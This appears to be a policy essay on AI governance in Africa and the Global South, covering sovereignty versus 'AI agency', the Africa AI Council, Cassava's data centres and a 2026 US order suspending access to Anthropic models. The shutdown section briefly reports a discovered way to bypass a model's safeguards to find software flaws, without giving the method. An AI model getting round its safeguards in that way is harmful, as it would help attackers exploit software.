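The strategy's timetable is slow for a field that changes this fast. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers institutions, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin only in 2028. The African Union reported that its 2025 policy dialogue on AI drew participants from more than 40 African countries, which shows interest but not implementation. The commentator Akinniyi told BusinessDay in June 2026 that carrying out the strategy remained the continent's biggest challenge.

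The African Union listed six countries with a separate AI strategy in 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By 2026 there were at least thirteen, the number Iluobe and Selvan examined. Regional groups have begun to follow. In *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, Whitehead (2026) reported in November that a draft for that bloc was before ministers. Anthony had named the East African Community the year before as a place where smaller countries could cooperate.

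### The Kigali declaration and the Africa AI Council

African governments went further at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. The summit's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025) lists 52 countries as signatories, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital technology, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts 49 countries.

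The declaration's signatories promised to buy AI on an "Africa-first" basis and to use the free trade area to help African products spread across borders. This is closer to Anthony's advice than the strategy is, because governments are large customers and can decide what they will pay for. But the signatories didn't say how much preference an African supplier should get, or what happens to a government that buys elsewhere. They also promised open African datasets and fair returns for the people the data come from, but didn't say how they would reconcile the two when a community objects to sharing.

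They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund for computing, companies, training and research. Munga, a fellow in Carnegie's Africa programme, wrote in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* in July 2026 that the fund had yet to take off. She compares it with an African Development Bank estimate that the continent falls short by $68 billion to $100 billion a year on infrastructure of all kinds. Even if governments and investors paid in the full amount, the fund would be smaller than one year's shortfall.

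The Africa AI Council has at least met. Anthony's 2025 article presents it as a creation of African nations through the African Union and a "natural forum" for agreeing on shared priorities, but the declaration put it under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the Union's commission co-chairs with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. The Council had no members when her article appeared in May 2025. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), Smart Africa's board formally set it up that November and tasked it with making recommendations.

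Seven of the Council's fifteen members are government ministers. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and the French-owned phone company Orange, as well as African researchers and entrepreneurs. The executives may know what would persuade their companies to invest, but their membership makes it awkward for the Council to agree on a common position against those companies. They also don't provide the link to headquarters proposed in the 2024 paper. The Google and Microsoft members run regional business and government relations, and Anthony complained that people in regional posts have little say over how AI works.

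The Council held its first meeting on January 24, 2026 (MEA Tech Watch, *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council*, 2026), and met in person in March at a trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) mentions progress on policy, training and partnerships but no specific decision. On December 1, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched another group, the AI Leaders Collective, which is meant to turn Africa's AI priorities into results (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026).

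In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) want the Council to convene a temporary working group on safety because they expect advanced AI to do disproportionate harm in Africa. Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, describes a separate Africa Public Interest AI Council that will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership. This work is closer to Anthony's concern for people with little power, whom ministers and company executives may not represent.

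### Seats at global meetings

Global South countries have gained many more places at international meetings since 2024. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series of global AI summits to be held in the Global South. The Global Partnership on AI, which according to the 2024 paper had struggled to expand beyond rich countries, met alongside the summit. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea co-chaired that meeting, and GPAI (2026) still described its mission as grounded in the OECD's AI principles.

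The summit also showed how a powerful country can adopt a term and change its meaning. Many governments wanted AI sovereignty, or control over their own AI, partly to depend less on American technology. According to *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, Washington instead presented sovereignty as something American technology could deliver, so both sides could support the term while wanting nearly opposite things.

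The UN has added two bodies under the Global Digital Compact, which countries agreed to in 2024. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk, and an international scientific panel writes an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks. Munga notes that the report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It gives small countries an assessment they couldn't afford to produce themselves, but neither body can require companies or governments to do anything.

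African officials are most prominent in the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs it, and its forty members include the African Union's infrastructure commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Munga sees a chance for them to set the agenda together. Kagame also chairs Smart Africa's board, and Nigeria and Togo have seats on the Africa AI Council. This overlap should make coordination easier, but it also means that a few governments represent the continent in several bodies.

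Munga cites the ITU's earlier commission on broadband as an example of what such a body can achieve. Over fifteen years, it made more than seventy recommendations and started a project to connect schools to the internet. It ended in 2025 without meeting its goal of getting everyone online, and only 36 percent of Africans use the internet. The new commission is just months old, so it is too early to judge, but its predecessor's record gives little reason to think that seats and recommendations are enough when members don't commit money.

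The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that global governance is necessary but can't work without national commitments and strong state institutions. This usefully corrects the 2024 paper's long list of forums, because even if a delegate secures good wording in Geneva, someone at home still has to inspect the software.

### Writing rules without market power

Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, argues that African governments already regulate AI at home through laws on data protection, automated decisions and public purchasing, often without calling it AI policy. A national council directs Egypt's AI strategy, and Morocco has aligned its data law with Europe's. South Africa limits automated decisions about people. Uganda, Kenya and Malawi have moved early to assert local control over data and automated decisions.

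Whether this counts as being ahead depends on what counts as an AI rule. Munga looks for laws written specifically for AI and finds that African countries are only beginning to move beyond strategies, with Nigeria among the first to prepare a law. Sidney's broader definition makes sense, because a limit on automated decisions protects people whatever the law is called. But he gives examples of rules with little evidence that they are enforced.

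He himself worries about what he calls "governance without power". Companies around the world adapt to European rules to keep their European customers. Africa's free trade area covers about 1.3 billion people, but the African Union's strategy puts its combined economy at about $3.4 trillion. The European Union's economy is more than five times as large. So even if every African government acted together, companies would have less to lose by leaving Africa than by leaving Europe. Low internet use makes the African market for AI even smaller.

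Market size matters less when the customer is a government. Sidney proposes shared purchasing standards, backed by audits and penalties, which may be the most practical form of the joint bargaining that Anthony and colleagues recommend. Several governments could agree to buy only systems whose suppliers report error rates for each group and give people a way to appeal. A supplier would then have to meet the same terms in all of those countries or lose the contracts. The rule would cover local suppliers as well as foreign ones, which matters because Telangana bought its welfare software from an Indian company. Enforcing it would require people who can check what suppliers report, and independent audits are still rare in Africa.

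## AI agency as an alternative to full AI sovereignty

Shared purchasing standards can improve what a foreign company sells to a country, but they can't guarantee that the company's home government will allow the sale. Partly for this reason, many governments want AI sovereignty, which in its strict sense means owning or controlling the whole AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, data, models, applications and skilled people. In her May 2025 article, Anthony argues that most countries can't manage this soon and would do better to strengthen their "AI agency". She doesn't formally define the term, but her examples suggest that it means a country's ability to steer how AI affects it while still depending on others for parts of the stack. In her title, she calls agency a shortcut on the path to sovereignty, so she disagrees with supporters of sovereignty mostly about where to start.

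### Why countries want sovereign AI

Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, often offer discounted credits in poorer countries. A health ministry that accepts them saves money immediately but may find it hard to switch providers later. Anthony asks what happens to hospitals, benefit payments or power grids if someone cuts off their cloud access. The question became more urgent for many governments when President Trump began pursuing his "America First" policies.

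Choosing a supplier is also a diplomatic decision, because Washington and Beijing may treat a contract for chips or data centres as a sign of allegiance. Chip companies benefit from this anxiety and have long used sovereignty to sell their products. The third motive is cultural, because commercial models are trained mostly on Western data. Anthony quotes Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital minister, who thinks AI is too consequential to import because it shapes "what you think, how you think, and how you operate".

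Many governments have acted on these motives. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* counts roughly 50 government-backed projects in about 30 countries outside the United States and China in 2024, and more since. But hardly any country can own the whole AI stack. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) divide the stack into ten layers and conclude that even the United States and China lack a fully integrated one. The only African country they list as a leader in any layer is South Africa, for physical inputs, which include minerals. Anthony also points to the environmental harm from data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and water, and from discarded electronics, much of which richer countries send to poorer ones.

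### Choosing which layers to own

Anthony's alternative is for countries to pool their bargaining power and some of their infrastructure, concentrate their own spending on the layers that matter most to them, and train people. She calls this selective spending "triage". A government identifies where foreign AI could do its people the most cultural or economic harm, then tries to control the layer responsible. If its main worry is that a language will die out, it might build a language model and put off building data centres. If the worry is that outsiders will take a community's recordings and sell them back, controlling data matters more than controlling chips.

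Her example is Singapore, as its digital minister, Josephine Teo, described it at the 2025 Paris AI summit. The government found that commercial models served English speakers better than speakers of Southeast Asian languages. It therefore focused on collecting and managing local data and learning to train models, and was willing to do the training in data centres abroad. Anthony puts the cost of Singapore's language model at more than $50 million. Using foreign data centres exposes Singapore to limited risk. If one became unavailable partway through training, the project would lose time and money, but once training is finished, Singapore can copy the model and run it elsewhere.

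Singapore's example is a weaker guide for poorer countries because Singapore is rich, and Tanner and colleagues rank it as a leader in skills and institutions, which a country needs most to choose its layers well. Costs can also grow after the first version. Taiwan began a similar model with about $7.4 million, but Anthony says it may need billions to reach wide use. She gives no figures on how well either model works or how many people use it. Pooling could make such a project more affordable. For example, if five countries with many Swahili speakers split a $50 million model equally, each would pay $10 million.

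The third part, training, is not only for engineers. Anthony wants support for institutions that teach lawyers, judges and civil society groups how to respond to AI. The Telangana food-card case suggests why, since it took a court order to get the cancelled cards checked. The case also shows a limit of sovereignty, because the system was already Indian-made.

### Building at home: the African AI Factory

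Supporters of national or continental capacity have a good reply to triage. A country that always rents its computing never trains the engineers who run data centres, and it keeps sending money abroad. It also has less to bargain with each year as other countries build their own capacity. At a November 2026 conference, Boyd Chislett, an executive at the African company Cassava Technologies, said that Africa has a fifth of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data centres (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*).

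Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is making the best-known attempt to change this. It originally planned to install chips from the American company Nvidia in South Africa by June 2025, and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to TechCentral's *Cassava Technologies to build ‘AI factory’ to serve Africa* (2025). An "AI factory" is a data centre designed to train and run AI models. iAfrica put the planned investment in the five sites at $720 million, with 3,000 processors in the first.

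The project is running late and is smaller than planned, but in November 2026 Tredger described the launch of a factory in Cape Town as recent. It has 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models). Chislett himself said this was not enough, and that Africa would need more than 100 megawatts of capacity to run 40,000 GPUs, a number he considered very small by American standards. The Cape Town site has a twentieth of that number. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that the site is already full and that Cassava wants to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for more chips. In September Cassava and Vodafone Business announced a factory in Egypt as part of a separate $1 billion data-centre project.

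A full data centre is decent evidence of demand, and African users can now keep their data and processing on the continent. But the factory still leaves Africa dependent on the United States, because its chips are American and ITWeb lists Google and Nvidia among Cassava's shareholders. Some of the new money may also come from American investors. By Anthony's method, the factory would count as a partial gain, since installed chips keep working even if the US government blocks the next shipment.

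The costs also support her argument. The five planned factories would cost $144 million each on average, nearly three times the figure she gives for Singapore's model. A government that can afford only one of the two must decide whether it more urgently needs computing or models suited to its people. For many African researchers the greater need may well be computing, so triage may sometimes mean choosing data centres.

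### Buying the American stack

The United States offers a faster route. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of companies put together packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps with diplomacy and finance. Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science and technology adviser, said in 2024 that each country wanted a say in its own destiny on AI (Ray, 2025, *Sovereign remedies*). The administration argues that a country gains control by using the best technology for its own purposes, whoever made it.

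The case for this is serious. A hospital that buys a good diagnostic system can help patients this year, and the supplier pays to improve it. Tanner and colleagues warn that domestic systems may be less capable and less secure, and that governments may end up with expensive equipment that few people use. Brookings, which published their report, takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sell AI, but it says donors don't influence its findings. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that Australia has no realistic alternative to American frontier AI, because security concerns rule out China, and should therefore work on getting good terms. An African government willing to buy from either the United States or China has more choice and perhaps a better bargaining position.

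A complete package is also the hardest to switch away from. If one group of companies supplies the chips, the model and the applications, replacing any part may mean replacing the rest. This matters more if the supplier is likely to be cut off, a risk that was mostly speculative when Anthony wrote.

### What others mean by agency

Akash Kapur made a related argument before Anthony's article appeared. In *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Agency*, a brief for the American think tank New America, he warns that sovereignty can free a country from foreign power and still enable repression and surveillance at home. His "digital agency" belongs to communities and individuals as well as governments. Anthony's article is mostly about governments, though her concern for courts and civil society suggests a similar view. The difference matters because a government could have strong national control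 over its AI and use it to watch its critics.

Tanner and colleagues call their version "managed interdependence". A government lists what it depends on at each layer, decides which risks it can afford to reduce, and spreads its purchases among suppliers whose systems work together. This is close to Anthony's triage, with more attention to contracts and technical standards.

The Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank, has tried to measure agency. Its tool, which Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page present in *Expanding AI sovereignty to AI agency*, covers 103 capabilities. For each one, assessors judge how well developed it is in the country, how much access, control, choice or leverage the country has over it, and how scarce it is worldwide. Together, the three judgements give an agency score. Scarcity matters because depending on foreign suppliers for something dozens of firms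 sell is much safer than depending on them for a chip only one firm can make. *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Australia had very high agency in eight of the 103, including critical minerals and medical data. More than 250 experts contributed to that assessment, which would be hard for a small, poor country to match.

Luca Belli, a researcher in Rio de Janeiro, offers the most useful definition of agency. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines it as the capacity to make autonomous choices while depending on others. Belli turns this definition into questions a government can answer about whether it can switch providers, impose conditions, adapt the technology, and take part in making the rules. These questions provide a way to tell whether a policy has worked, which Anthony's article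 lacks. They also expose what Belli calls "sovereignty-washing", such as a "national" AI system built on a model that a foreign company controls.

### The shutdown of June 2026

A US government order partly answered Anthony's question about lost access thirteen months after she asked it. On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Several accounts describe the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

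Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get the model to find software flaws. Anthropic thought the order was an overreaction but strengthened the safeguards.

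Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners when the controls ended.

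The episode weakens the case for relying wholly on American AI. The US government acted without warning, and it allowed American organisations to regain access before foreign ones. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so a foreign customer could hardly have prepared for the order or appealed against it.

It was still a mild test of what Anthony feared. The models were three days old, so few hospitals or ministries can have depended on them yet. Users who could switch to an older model or another company's product had agency in Belli's sense and probably lost little. A better test came in 2025, when US sanctions on a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court reportedly disrupted the court's access to technology it already relied on.

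*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), an article in the Australian security journal The Strategist, uses both events to criticize the idea of agency. It argues that bargaining for access is only "managed dependency". Australia can offer minerals, but these don't compel a country that controls the leading models to share them, and if that country decides to withdraw access, Australia loses it all at once. The article appeared before the models returned, but their return doesn't answer the objection. Both Anthropic and Bove attribute it to an understanding between the company and the US government, and neither mentions pressure from foreign governments.

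The Lowy Institute, another Australian think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the shutdown. It wants countries to act together, using their control over minerals and energy to prevent any single power from dominating. This may work over many years, but a threat to stop selling minerals is slow to take effect and costs the seller money, so it does little for a hospital whose system has just gone down.

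The shutdown therefore supports Anthony's case for working out in advance which services must survive a crisis, but it gives little support to the case for bargaining as a way to protect access during one. The Strategist's remedy is to identify the capabilities that a country must control and build those at home. This also sets priorities, but by a stricter test, and Anthony could accept it for a few essential services.

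### Whether open-weight models reduce dependence

One way to protect such a service is to run it on an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. No government can recall a copy already on a server in Lagos. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which gives countries an alternative to American companies.

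Anthropic's account of the shutdown contains some evidence that this alternative is real. The company tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the US government, and found that Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. A user who had lost Fable could therefore have done that task with Kimi. But the test covers only one narrow task, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable was no more dangerous than its rivals.

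Open weights remove one kind of dependence but leave others. The user still needs chips, which are often American. A Chinese developer could also stop publishing new versions, by its own choice or on Beijing's orders. Chinese models tend to follow Chinese rules on sensitive political subjects, so a government worried about imported values may be importing different ones. Belli adds that a country without people who can modify and check an open model remains passively dependent on whoever made it, a point that fits the 2024 paper's doubts about openness.

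These problems are smaller for a country that has local computing and some skilled staff. In October 2026, Cassava Technologies announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* that it would run Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose weights Nvidia publishes, on its own African infrastructure. A clinic that used such a service could in principle move to a Chinese model on the same chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily switch off both models. The clinic could stay open, though it might have to use an ageing model for a while.

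### Whether countries can share the cost

Few poor countries can afford this alone, so much of Anthony's case depends on their pooling resources. Besides joint bargaining, she suggests that neighbours invest together in data centres and agree on secure ways to share data, which would give them larger and more representative datasets for training models. She points to early steps such as a Caribbean initiative with UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, and a guide for small states from Singapore and Rwanda, though both spread advice, which is much easier to share than money or equipment.

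Europe shows that governments can share computing. The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC programme. One of them, LUMI in Finland, serves a group of mostly small countries, and researchers have used it to train language models for Finnish and other Nordic languages. But LUMI runs on American chips, and its backers are rich countries with dependable electricity and long experience running joint institutions.

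Belli thinks the hard part is sustaining such arrangements when members differ in wealth and skill and each wants the facilities at home. An African data centre shared by several governments would face these problems from the start. The host country would get the jobs and legal power over the building, while the other members would have to trust it not to cut them off in a dispute. They could reduce that risk by keeping copies of their data and models in a second country, at extra cost. If the Africa AI Fund ever gets going, it could pay for a trial. Cassava's sites are the closest thing Africa has to shared computing for AI, but Cassava is a private company and decides who can use them.
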